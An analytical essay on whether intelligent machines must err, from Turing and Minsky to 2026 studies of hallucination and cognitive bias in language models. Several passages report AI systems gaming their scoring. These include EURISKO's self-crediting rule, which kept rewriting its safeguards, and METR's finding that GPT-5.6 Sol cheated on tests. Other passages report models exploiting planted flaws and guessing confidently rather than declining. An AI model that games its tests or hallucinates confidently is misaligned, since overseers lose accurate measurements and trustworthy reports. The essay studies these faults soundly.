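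Turing replied that designers could let the machine give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, but people overlook this and give them another chance. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He thought several theorems amounted to almost exactly this, but they put no limit on how much intelligence a machine might show if nobody expected it to be infallible.

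The proof is short. Suppose a program, J, can read the text of any other program and report whether that program will ever print "yes".

1. Write another program, C, that gives its own text to J and waits for the report.
2. If J reports that C will print "yes", C stops without printing anything.
3. If J reports that C will never print "yes", C prints it.
4. Whatever J reports about C is therefore wrong, and J can avoid the error only by never reporting.

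A program asked every question of this kind will get some wrong or fail to answer them, however long it runs. Turing added in his 1950 paper that people should not be very pleased when a machine gives a wrong answer, because they give many themselves. A person who finds a question that one machine cannot answer correctly has beaten only that machine, and another may answer it correctly.

However, an infallible machine is possible. It could go through all possible proofs in order of length and answer only when it found one. It would search for ever if a formula had no proof. Turing's conclusion needs the further premise that an intelligent machine must attempt questions it has no sure way of settling, which is a fair description of what mathematicians do. Even then, the theorem proves only that the machine must make a very small number of errors. J must fail on C, which someone wrote to defeat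 it, but it might still be right about every program that anybody wanted to run.

Turing had a more practical reason to expect mistakes. He thought that people who claimed machines can't make mistakes were confusing errors of functioning, in which a part breaks and the machine does something its designers didn't intend, with errors of conclusion, in which every part works but the machine types a false statement. A machine that draws general conclusions from examples will sometimes make errors of conclusion, because examples can mislead. Turing remarked that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. A machine given examples of only English speakers could make the same mistake even if all its parts worked.

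### Simon on limited time

Turing's theorem applies even to a machine with unlimited time and memory. Simon started from the fact that real decision-makers have little of either. Economists in the 1950s usually described a rational person as someone who knows all her options, works out what each would lead to and takes the best. In his theory of bounded rationality, Simon instead described someone who sets a standard and takes the first option that meets it. He called this satisficing.

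Suppose a house seller gets one offer a week, and any price from £200,000 to £300,000 is equally likely. If she takes the first offer of at least £280,000, she will on average wait five weeks and get £290,000. If she could collect twenty offers and then take the best, she would get about £295,000 on average, so fifteen more weeks would bring her only about £5,000 more. Her quick rule will sometimes fail, since she may take £281,000 a week before someone would have offered £299,000, but it could still be the better rule.

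Simon thought machines were in the same position. In a 1975 lecture, he and Newell described the task of intelligence as preventing the exponential explosion of search. A machine with unlimited time would not need to be intelligent in this sense, because it could try everything. On this view, heuristics are part of intelligence, and so is the risk that they fail.

Better hardware can still remove this kind of fault from a particular task. Samuel's draughts program could lose because it examined only some lines of play. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved by computer that draughts under American rules is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and their program can't lose. Nobody has done the same for chess, which has far more positions. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy doesn't even have a complete list of options to search.

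### Minsky on consistency

In the 1970s Minsky wrote that consistency was not necessary, or even desirable, in a developing intelligence. By the ordinary rules of logic, a single contradiction is disastrous because it lets a program prove any statement. Suppose a program believes both that a shop is open and that it is not open. From "the shop is open" it can infer "the shop is open or the moon is made of cheese". Since it also believes that the shop is not open, it can infer that the moon is made of cheese.

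In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) wrote that what people know "already overflows with contradictions; still we survive". He thought engineers should make machines reasonably careful and accept that some chance of mistakes would remain. In his view, people cope because they understand each idea in several ways. For example, a child can tell that there are three bricks by counting them or by matching them with three other things, and if one method fails, she can use the other.

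Mathematicians prefer long chains of definitions in which each step depends on as little as possible. Minsky observed that a single mistake breaks such a chain, and that mathematicians want this because they then notice the mistake at once. His own design has a weakness here, since a machine that can work around a false belief may also keep it for years.

Minsky's examples show that an intelligent mind can be inconsistent, but not that it has to be. The best reason to think it has to be is again limited time, because checking beliefs for consistency can take too long. If each of 300 beliefs may be true or false, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Clever methods can often rule out most combinations, but every known method takes exponentially longer on the hardest cases. A machine that kept learning could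 not check each new belief against all the others in this way, so some contradictions would probably get through.

Limited search can also leave a program with a solution that isn't the best one. Minsky compared the General Problem Solver's method to climbing a hill in the dark by always stepping upwards. The climber may end up on a small peak and never reach the summit. Programs can plan further ahead or use analogies, but nobody had found a general way to reach the highest peak every time. Minsky thought the same was true of people, who are "almost always stuck on local peaks" too. Still, he thought only "some form of quiet desperation" would lead people to treat the ability to err as a precious gift.

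### Feynman's answers

On 26 September 1985, the physicist Richard Feynman gave a lecture on how computers work, *Hardware, Software and Heuristics*. An audience member asked him whether a machine would ever think like human beings and be more intelligent than they are. Feynman treated these as separate questions, according to an online transcript, *Richard Feynman's Lecture on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

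Feynman didn't expect machines to think like people, because engineers try to make things work as efficiently as they can with the materials they have. Someone who wants to travel fast over the ground could study a cheetah and build mechanical legs, but wheels are easier. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Computers also do arithmetic differently from people, and he thought making them do it the human way would be going backwards. He called human arithmetic slow, cumbersome and full of errors.

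Richard Feynman said that whether machines would be more intelligent than people depended on what "intelligent" meant. They already played chess better than most people, and he expected them to beat everyone some day. He complained that people weren't impressed until a machine could beat the masters, as if every human being were a master at everything. To show how limited human memory is, he read out fourteen digits and asked whether anyone could repeat them. He said a computer could take 50,000 digits, return them in reverse order and add them up.

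Feynman thought people were still much better than computers at recognising things. They know Jane by her walk, and Jack by the way his hair flips, even from far away. A computer could store many photographs of Jack, but the next time he appeared, the light, the distance and the tilt of his head would be different. Nobody had found a procedure that allowed for these differences at a reasonable speed. Matching fingerprints was also hard, because the finger might be dirty or pressed down at another angle. Still, he thought computers were almost ready to do it.

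Veisdal (2019), in *Richard Feynman on Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that machine learning later solved the recognition problem Feynman described. Feynman had said only that recognition was difficult for machines "at the present time". He also found it very hard to define anything precise that people can do and a computer never will. He distrusted attempts to add requirements, such as whether a machine feels good while it works, and compared them to asking whether it can scratch the lice out of its hair.

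Another questioner asked whether computers could discover new ideas by themselves. Feynman expected them to forecast the weather better than people someday, because they could compare more cases and use more variables before the forecast was due. But people would have given them the procedure. He then told the story of a program by Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, to show what could happen when people don't supply the procedure.

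### EURISKO

Lenat's program, EURISKO, was a collection of heuristics that could change its own heuristics and invent new ones. Feynman described how it learned:

1. The program followed some of its heuristics, such as "try extreme cases", to produce a new design or idea.
2. It calculated how good the result was.
3. If the result was an improvement, it raised the rating of the heuristics that had helped.
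4. It used the highest-rated heuristics first the next time.

Lenat entered his program EURISKO in a war game in which players design a fleet on a fixed budget. A thick rulebook sets the price and effect of every gun and piece of armour. In Feynman's version of the story, EURISKO won the Californian championship with one enormous battleship that carried all the armour. The organisers changed the rules, and it won the next year with 100,000 tiny boats, each with a single gun. They did not let Lenat play in the third year.

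Lenat's own 1983 account is less like a fable. The game was Traveller, and the ships were spaceships. His winning fleet in 1981 had 96 small, slow ships with many small weapons, so the giant battleship seems to be a mistake. After the organisers changed the rules, he won again in 1982 with a fleet that destroyed its own damaged ships so they wouldn't slow the others down. He withdrew when the organisers said they would end the tournament if he won a third time.

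Feynman also gave the machine nearly all the credit. Lenat had reviewed its results every morning and steered it away from unpromising ideas. He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the victory and EURISKO with 40 per cent, and thought neither could have won alone. In a 1984 paper, he and John Seely Brown examined why EURISKO and an earlier program of his had seemed to work so well. They concluded that the earlier program's mathematical discoveries depended heavily on the programming language he had chosen, in which a small change to one mathematical idea often produced another meaningful one.

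Feynman then described two bugs. In the first, Lenat found one morning that the program had spent all night using heuristic 693, which it had invented and which had a rating of 999 out of 1,000. The heuristic was to always give the credit to heuristic 693. Lenat's own account differs slightly. He called the rule H59, and it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. In both accounts, the rule earned the same rating without discovering anything.

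The other bug was a rule that made EURISKO ignore a whole class of heuristics, which saved a lot of time but kept it from accomplishing anything. *Richard Feynman's Lecture on Artificial Intelligence* is garbled at this point, but Lenat explained that the rule called for deleting every heuristic the machine had made. The machine had made that rule too, so it was one of the first to be deleted, which fixed the problem.

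Feynman said that both bugs showed intelligence, and that anyone who builds an intelligent machine will get "all kinds of crazy ways of avoiding labor". He thought people were getting close to intelligent machines, but that the machines were showing "the necessary weaknesses of intelligence". Open Culture's *Will Machines Ever Truly Think?* gives this wording, while the online transcript has "of intelligent machines" in place of "of intelligence".

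### Whether the weaknesses are necessary

Feynman didn't say why such weaknesses were necessary, but his examples suggest a reason. EURISKO found its fleets by searching for anything that scored well under the rules of the game, including designs that sensible players thought silly. The same ability produced H59, which scored well under the program's own rating system but wasn't what Lenat wanted. A program that could find only the solutions he expected would have found neither the fleets nor H59.

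Lenat removed the self-crediting rule, however. This was difficult at first because EURISKO's rules could rewrite its code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small part of the program that the rest could not change. The weakness had arisen because Lenat left the ratings where the rules could alter them. EURISKO's intelligence did not require it, since the program could still look for unusual ideas after the change.

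Not all faults come from the same place, and the word "necessary" fits some much better than others.

| Source of the fault | Example | What would remove it | Must a machine have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Program J is wrong or silent about program C | Nothing, for a machine that faces every question | Yes, though its designers can choose silence over error |
| Limited time, memory or data | A chess move that looks good for six turns loses on the eighth | More resources, for that particular task | Yes, on large enough tasks |
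| Learning from an imperfect score | EURISKO's rule credits itself | A score that matches the aim and that the learner can't alter | Only where nobody can supply such a score |
| The human body and its evolution | A listener forgets most of Feynman's fourteen digits | Different materials | No, though it may copy some of these faults from people |

An imperfect score can cause faults in less blatant ways than H59. Suppose a program rates many rules, and each rating is the rule's true value plus a random error. If value and error both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best-rated of 10 rules will have a rating of about 2.2 on average, of which 1.1 will be error. The best-rated of 1,000 will have a rating of about 4.6, of which 2.3 will be error. Rating more rules therefore tends to find a better one, but its rating also tends to overstate its value by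 more. H59 was worse because it could raise its own rating without having any value.

For some tasks, the score measures exactly what people want. A chess program that aims for checkmate can reach it only by winning, and a program that checks each step can tell whether a proof is valid. Most aims are harder to measure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how developers train language models on the judgements of people who often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, so a model can score well with a fluent but made-up answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Wiener warned in 1960 about machines given a purpose that only resembles the one people want.

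### Quirks of the human mind

Some writers think other human faults are necessary too. The data scientist Herbert Roitblat, in *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, argues that people's departures from logic make human intelligence possible. Most healthy adults can repeat only about seven digits. In one study, people who had seen 10,000 pictures for a few seconds each could later pick the one they had seen from a pair about 83 per cent of the time. But Americans who tried to draw a penny from memory got only about three of its eight main features.

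One way to test his claim is to ask what a machine would lose without the quirk. A computer that stores 50,000 digits loses nothing by lacking the human memory limit. Even that limit depends partly on method, since one person Roitblat mentions learned to repeat 81 digits by grouping them into running times and dates. Hasty generalisation, however, has a benefit. A child who concludes after one visit that people always eat candy floss at the zoo is wrong, but the same habit lets her learn from very few examples. A machine that learns quickly from little data will make similar mistakes, whatever it is made of.

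The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied a quirk that is harder to classify. They asked people to choose between two treatments for a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the certain option was described as saving 200 lives, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble. When the same outcome was described as letting 400 die, only 22 per cent did. A machine could easily work out that 600 − 400 = 200 and give the same answer both times. But recognising that two descriptions mean the same thing can be harder, and a recent theorem concerns cases where it is impossible.

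### The consistent reasoning paradox

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, use "consistent reasoning" to mean answering a problem correctly however it is worded. They show that a program can always answer some simple arithmetic problems correctly if each problem comes in one fixed wording. A program that accepts every wording of these problems and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory.

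In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1. Two treatments deliver the drug at rates a₁ and a₂ per second, and the program must find how long to use each to minimize the total time. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, the patient should receive only the second treatment, which takes 2 seconds instead of 10. If the rates are equal, any division of the time is equally good.

The difficulty comes from how the rates may be written. Following Turing's 1936 work, Bastounis and colleagues allow a sentence to describe a number with a computer program that prints it to any precision the reader chooses. Suppose exactly one problem in the collection has equal rates.

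- If each problem has one fixed wording, a program can store the wording of the equal-rates problem together with a correct answer. For every other problem, it compares the digits until the rates differ and chooses the faster treatment. It is never wrong.
- If any wording is allowed, the equal-rates problem has infinitely many, and no program can recognise them all. When two rates agree for a million digits, they may be equal or may differ at the next digit. A program that has to answer must stop comparing at some point. Someone who knows its code can write a rate that differs just after that point, in the direction that makes the answer wrong.

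This is essentially the trick used in program C against program J. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that detecting these errors is harder than solving the problems, and that no randomized method can detect them on every input with more than a 50% chance of success. In one case, a program can give the right answer, but no program can give a logically correct explanation of it.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The program must always answer, must accept any wording and must be exactly right. In the dosage example, if a program compared only twenty digits and chose the wrong treatment, the patient would lose no measurable time. The sentences on which a program fails can also be very long. The guaranteed length is that of the program plus about 3,300 characters, which could mean hundreds of billions of characters for a large language model. Bastounis and colleagues say that shorter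 ones exist.

Their claim about human intelligence is weaker than their mathematics. They argue that a machine with human-level intelligence must pass the Turing test, and must reason consistently to do so. People don't reason consistently in the required sense. They give different answers about the 600 patients when the wording changes, and nobody can tell in every case whether two programs will print the same digits forever. A machine could therefore match people without meeting the condition that makes the errors unavoidable.

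A simpler theorem by Xu and colleagues (2024) is about language models. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), they prove that no such model can agree with every computable source of truth on all inputs. Bastounis and colleagues say older mathematics already implies that some errors are inevitable. Their new result is that errors appear even on problems that another program always gets right.

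### Birthdays and guesswork

Language models make false statements every day. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. False statements presented as fact are called hallucinations, and the paper explains them statistically.

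In the first stage of training, a language model learns which pieces of text are likely in a very large collection. One can use such a model to judge whether a plausible statement is true, by counting it as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this judge on a mixture of half true statements and half false ones chosen at random. They then prove that

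rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of true statements and E the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, measures how far off the model's probabilities are overall for the statements it counts as true. They argue that δ is small after the first stage of training. For a person's birthday, V is 1 and E is 364. If the model misjudges 10 per cent of the statements and δ is 0.01, at least 0.20 − 0.003 − 0.01, or nearly 19 per cent, of the statements it produces will be false.

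Birthdays are difficult for language models because they follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell from examples, but it can't work out Kalai's birthday from other people's. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" finds that the rate of hallucination about such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 per cent wrong. The idea comes from a method I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating how much remains unseen. If a birdwatcher has seen many of the species on her list only once, there are probably many more she has not seen at all.

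Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, so real text could lead to more errors. But they don't prove that every model hallucinates. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites true sentences from its training data. Both avoid errors by failing at the task of the first stage of training, which is to match the full range of the language. The theorem therefore applies to models built to match that range, not to every possible model.

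It also doesn't explain why later training fails to remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how tests are scored. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of gaining a point and loses nothing if it is wrong. Students guess in exams for the same reason. This is a fault of the imperfect-score kind, and people could correct it by changing the scoring. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75 per cent.

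### Saying "I don't know"

The main reply to all these arguments, which Bastounis and colleagues also make, is that a machine does not have to answer. They prove that a program can accept any wording of their problems, work for a set number of minutes, and then give either a correct answer with a correct explanation or "I don't know". Given enough minutes, it will solve any problem in the collection that has only one right answer. On the problem with equal rates, it will always output "I don't know".

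Even a model that declines to answer only when it doesn't know will withhold some guesses that would have been right. Suppose it knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has an even chance on each of the other 40. If it always answers, it will get about 80 right and 20 wrong. If it answers only when it knows, it will get 60 right and none wrong, so its users will lose about 20 correct answers to avoid about 20 false ones. That is worthwhile when calculating drug doses but not in a pub quiz.

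The model must also tell which questions it can answer correctly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But these estimates are sometimes wrong, so a model that relies on them will occasionally withhold an answer it knows or state a falsehood with confidence.

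Checking for errors also takes time. In his 1947 lecture, Turing wanted programs for the ACE to test frequently whether equations that ought to hold did hold, and to stop if one failed. He also considered estimating errors by running a job several times with different rounding each time, but thought this would waste machine time and leave much in doubt.

A check is most useful when it doesn't share the faults of the work it checks. If a program gets 10 per cent of its answers wrong and an independent checker catches nine errors in ten, only 1 per cent of the answers will be wrong and unnoticed. If the checker learned from the same misleading examples as the program, it may catch almost none of the errors. For the same reason, looking up a birthday in a register is a much better check than asking the program again.

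In some kinds of work, nobody can decline to answer. A chess player who can't find the best move must still make one before the clock runs out. An air traffic controller with two aircraft on converging courses can't wait until she is certain, because if she says nothing they will stay on those courses.

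## Which weaknesses present AI systems show

A weakness that comes from limited time or memory should shrink as machines get more of both. One that language models learn from human writing should resemble the human version, and one that comes from a faulty score should last as long as people use that score. Experiments on the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 provide a first check of these expectations.

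### Shortcuts

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do on software tasks. It used the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length here is METR's estimate of how long a skilled person would take. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself can run.

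The result depended on how METR treated cheating. METR says a model cheats when it improves its result by exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
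| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR considers reliable |

A simple curve shows why the estimate can change so much. Suppose a model with horizon h completes a task that takes a person t hours with probability h/(h + t). With a horizon of 11.3 hours, it would complete 92 per cent of one-hour tasks and 32 per cent of 24-hour tasks. With a horizon of 270 hours, it would complete 99.6 per cent of the one-hour tasks and 92 per cent of the 24-hour tasks. The two models would perform similarly on short tasks, so the estimate depends mainly on the long ones. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several informative long tasks.

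METR called none of the three figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success treats finding a loophole as equal to doing the work. METR also thought the wording of its instructions could affect how often a model cheats. It relied instead on other test results and the long-term trend, and concluded Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6.

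Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted flaws in 21 text games so that software could record whenever a model used one, whereas METR had to find the cheating after it happened. They tested twelve models in runs of three games each. On average, models used a planted flaw in 17.2 per cent of runs, with rates ranging from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rate also varied with the kind of flaw. GLM-5.1 used one kind in 60 per cent of runs and another in under 6 per cent.

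Further experiments on five of the models showed what changes the rate:

- Most models used the flaws more often as the puzzles got harder.
- Forbidding it reduced the behaviour but did not stop it.
- Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference.
- In a word game that three models played ten times in a row, a model that had used a flaw once nearly always did so again.

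The two models that won most often in honest play also cheated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58 per cent of its honest games and used flaws in 9.5 per cent of runs, while GLM-5.1 won 57 per cent and used flaws in 25.9 per cent. Roth and colleagues did not test people, so their results can't show whether a person with the same opportunities would cheat less.

Other studies seem to disagree about whether more capable models cheat more or less. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that reward hacking on programming problems fell as Anthropic's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, became more capable. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, and found that stronger models generally cheated more.

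Both results make sense if models take shortcuts mainly when honest work fails. Suppose a weaker model fails 40 of 100 ordinary tasks and finds a shortcut in a fifth of those, so it cheats 8 times. A stronger model fails only 10 and finds a shortcut in half of them, so it cheats 5 times. At the same rates, on 100 impossible tasks, the weaker model cheats 20 times and the stronger one 50. *EvilGenie* acknowledges that the behaviour may only have moved to harder tasks.

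Training also matters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured an exploit rate of 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by rewarding correct results. The related DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 0.6 per cent, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that describes the comparison as suggestive evidence from a single model family. The survey also warns against pooling rates from different tests or using them to infer a general effect of model size.

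### Probability

One of psychologists' standard tests of how people judge probabilities concerns base rates. Suppose 1 per cent of people have a disease, and a test detects 90 per cent of cases but flags 10 per cent of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 who are ill test positive, and so do 990 of the 9,900 who are healthy. Someone with a positive result therefore has a 90 in 1,080 chance of being ill, or 8.3 per cent. People often neglect the base rate and give an answer much closer to 90 per cent.

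A 2024 study cited in *CogBias* (2026) found that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. Newer models do much better when the numbers are stated plainly. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) used problems with these same percentages. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave almost exactly the right answers, and even Qwen3-8B, a small model, came close.

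Models that answered without reasoning first did much worse when Jhang put the percentages into a story. Qwen3-8B was off by 26 percentage points on average, and NVIDIA's much larger Nemotron 3.5 was off by 24. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, was off by less than a tenth of a point.

In a later test of four models, Jhang changed only the instructions. The models' average error was 5.05 points when they were told to give a single number and 0.76 when they were told to work through the arithmetic first. Working through the arithmetic also removed a framing effect like the one in the choice about 600 patients. The models' answers had differed by 9.2 points depending on whether a problem gave success rates or the matching failure rates, and that difference fell to zero.

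This is good evidence that these errors come from too little computation, because the models had already learned how to do the sum and avoided the mistake when they had room to work it out. A longer answer isn't enough, though. When Jhang asked for five estimates with a weight for each, the base-rate error rose to 10.5 points.

In another standard test, the subject reads a description of a woman and judges whether she is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The first must be at least as probable as the second, but many people choose the second because it fits the description. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. According to a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues, cited by Jhang, GPT-5 made such errors in 18.8 per cent of judgements and people in 58.5 per cent. *OptimismBench* (2026) found none in English-language tests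 of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The same two models often broke another rule of probability. *OptimismBench* checked whether their estimates kept moving in the right direction as a dose increased. Opus 4.6 reversed direction in 29.2 per cent of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 33.3 per cent. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 29.3 per cent, so the more capable models had no advantage.

The conjunction problem is famous, and its answer probably appears many times in models' training data. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave one model, Jev, the original problem 500 times and an edited version with the same logic 500 times. Jev got the original right every time and the edited version wrong every time. One model is a small sample, but the result shows that a model can score perfectly on a well-known test and still make the error it is meant to detect.

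### Anchors and preferences

An anchor is a number that pulls an estimate towards itself even though it is irrelevant. Jhang asked models factual questions after showing them a number and telling them it came from an unrelated random generator. One number was 1.5 times the true answer, and the other was the true answer divided by 1.5. Qwen3-8B's estimates were typically about 2.15 times as high after the high number as after the low one, close to the ratio of 2.25 between the two numbers. For gpt-oss-120b the ratio was about 1.03, and the effect was also small in GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These models may have been less affected because they already knew more of the answers.

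In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, on 30 management decisions, which often have no answer to look up. Each decision had a neutral version and a version designed to trigger one of six human biases. A score of +1 meant the largest possible shift in the direction people usually move, and −1 the largest in the opposite direction.

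Anchoring was the only bias that clearly affected the models in the same direction as people. Its average score was +0.16, or about one and a half steps on an 11-point scale, and it appeared in all seven models. Framing averaged −0.34, so wording changed the models' answers, but in the opposite direction from people's. Confirmation bias, loss aversion and the tendency to persist with a failing plan also leaned the opposite way in every model, but five questions for each bias were too few to establish that.

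Kraishan varied how much text the reasoning models could use to think, and none became reliably less biased as it used more. As a group, they were no less biased than similar models that answered immediately. An instruction to restate every number before answering slightly lowered anchoring on all five anchoring questions, though this could be chance.

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had found the reverse in simulated price negotiations, where reasoning models were less prone to anchoring. The studies used different tasks and models, and Kraishan's models rarely reasoned at length. An anchor in a management question may also carry information. A manager asked whether she intends to spend more than 74 per cent of a budget on something could reasonably take the figure as a hint about what is normal. More reasoning would not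 remove that kind of anchoring, and perhaps it should not.

The backward framing result also needs caution. Kraishan took the questions from an existing collection, and the researchers who built it had reported shifts in the human direction. The reversal in all seven models might come from how developers now train them, but a fault in a few questions could also produce it. Kraishan did not test people on the same 30 questions.

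Loss aversion raises a different problem because it concerns what people want rather than what they believe. Most people who have just received $1,000 prefer a sure extra $500 to an even chance of an extra $1,000. Most of those who have just received $2,000 would rather risk an even chance of losing $1,000 than lose $500 for certain. In both cases, the choice is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and having an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000.

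Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave questions like these to models from 2023 and 2024. Better models made fewer mistakes on questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two out of ten correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. On questions about preferences, better models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the usual human answer to one of six questions, and Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may explain this. The newer models in Kraishan's study leaned away from human loss aversion, so the trend may not have lasted.

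### Human text or too little computation

Researchers call the first stage of a language model's training, on mostly human writing, pretraining. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples that teach it to follow instructions. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to find out which stage produces human-like biases. They took two small models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, that showed different biases after fine-tuning, and swapped the fine-tuning data:

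1. They fine-tuned each pretrained model on its own examples and on the other's.
2. They repeated this with three random starting points, to see how much the results varied by chance.
3. They scored every resulting model on 32 biases and compared the patterns.

Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, so pretraining seems to matter more. This fits the idea that biases come from human text. But OLMo and T5 also differ in their internal design, and swapping the fine-tuning data can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of the pretraining text. Both models are also far weaker than those in use in 2026.

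The two explanations seem to apply to different errors. Base-rate neglect fades when a model has room to calculate, even though it is common in human writing. Preferences and responses to anchors don't fade, and they vary with how developers train a model. Errors of the first kind give little support to Roitblat's claim that human quirks make intelligence possible, since models that lost them also became better at the task.

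### False answers and silence

Kalai and colleagues blamed hallucination partly on tests that reward guessing. In an example published alongside their paper in September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for language models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

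On a test that counts only right answers, o4-mini scores two points higher than the newer model. If the test also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, o4-mini scores −51 and the newer model scores −4. The newer model gave fewer wrong answers because it declined to answer more often. Greater knowledge doesn't explain the difference, since it got slightly fewer questions right.

A model can also answer more questions correctly without becoming more likely to decline the ones it can't answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reported in November 2025 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 53 per cent of its difficult factual questions correctly, the best result up to then. The model gave wrong answers to 88 per cent of the remaining questions instead of declining to answer, or about 41 wrong answers per 100 questions asked.

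These figures suggest that a model's knowledge and its tendency to decline to answer can change separately, so a more capable model does not necessarily hallucinate less. Neither comparison includes people, and both predate the leading models of late 2026.

### Games without instructions

People have long been better than machines at working out what to do in a new situation. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, measures this ability with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal. According to *Schema* (2026), the test has 25 public games and 110 private ones reserved for official evaluations and competitions, so that developers can't train their models on them.

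The score rewards players who learn quickly. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), if a typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and a model takes *a* actions, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with at most a small bonus for beating the person. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent.

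The organisers say that people can solve every game, though not every person necessarily can. *VISTA* (2026) reports that 486 members of the public took part, that ten people tried each game, and that the organisers kept a game if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

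In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on one version of the test and 99.9 per cent on another. The games were the same, but the harness was different. A harness is the program that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two:

- The Standard harness works in the same way for every company's models. A model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write.
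- The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories instead of losing them.

A player under the Standard harness is like someone who forgets his reasoning after every move and has to rely on notes. Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort show that memory mattered more than the amount of thinking.

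| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter and reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain better at learning from few actions, but acknowledges that Astra has overtaken them on this measure.

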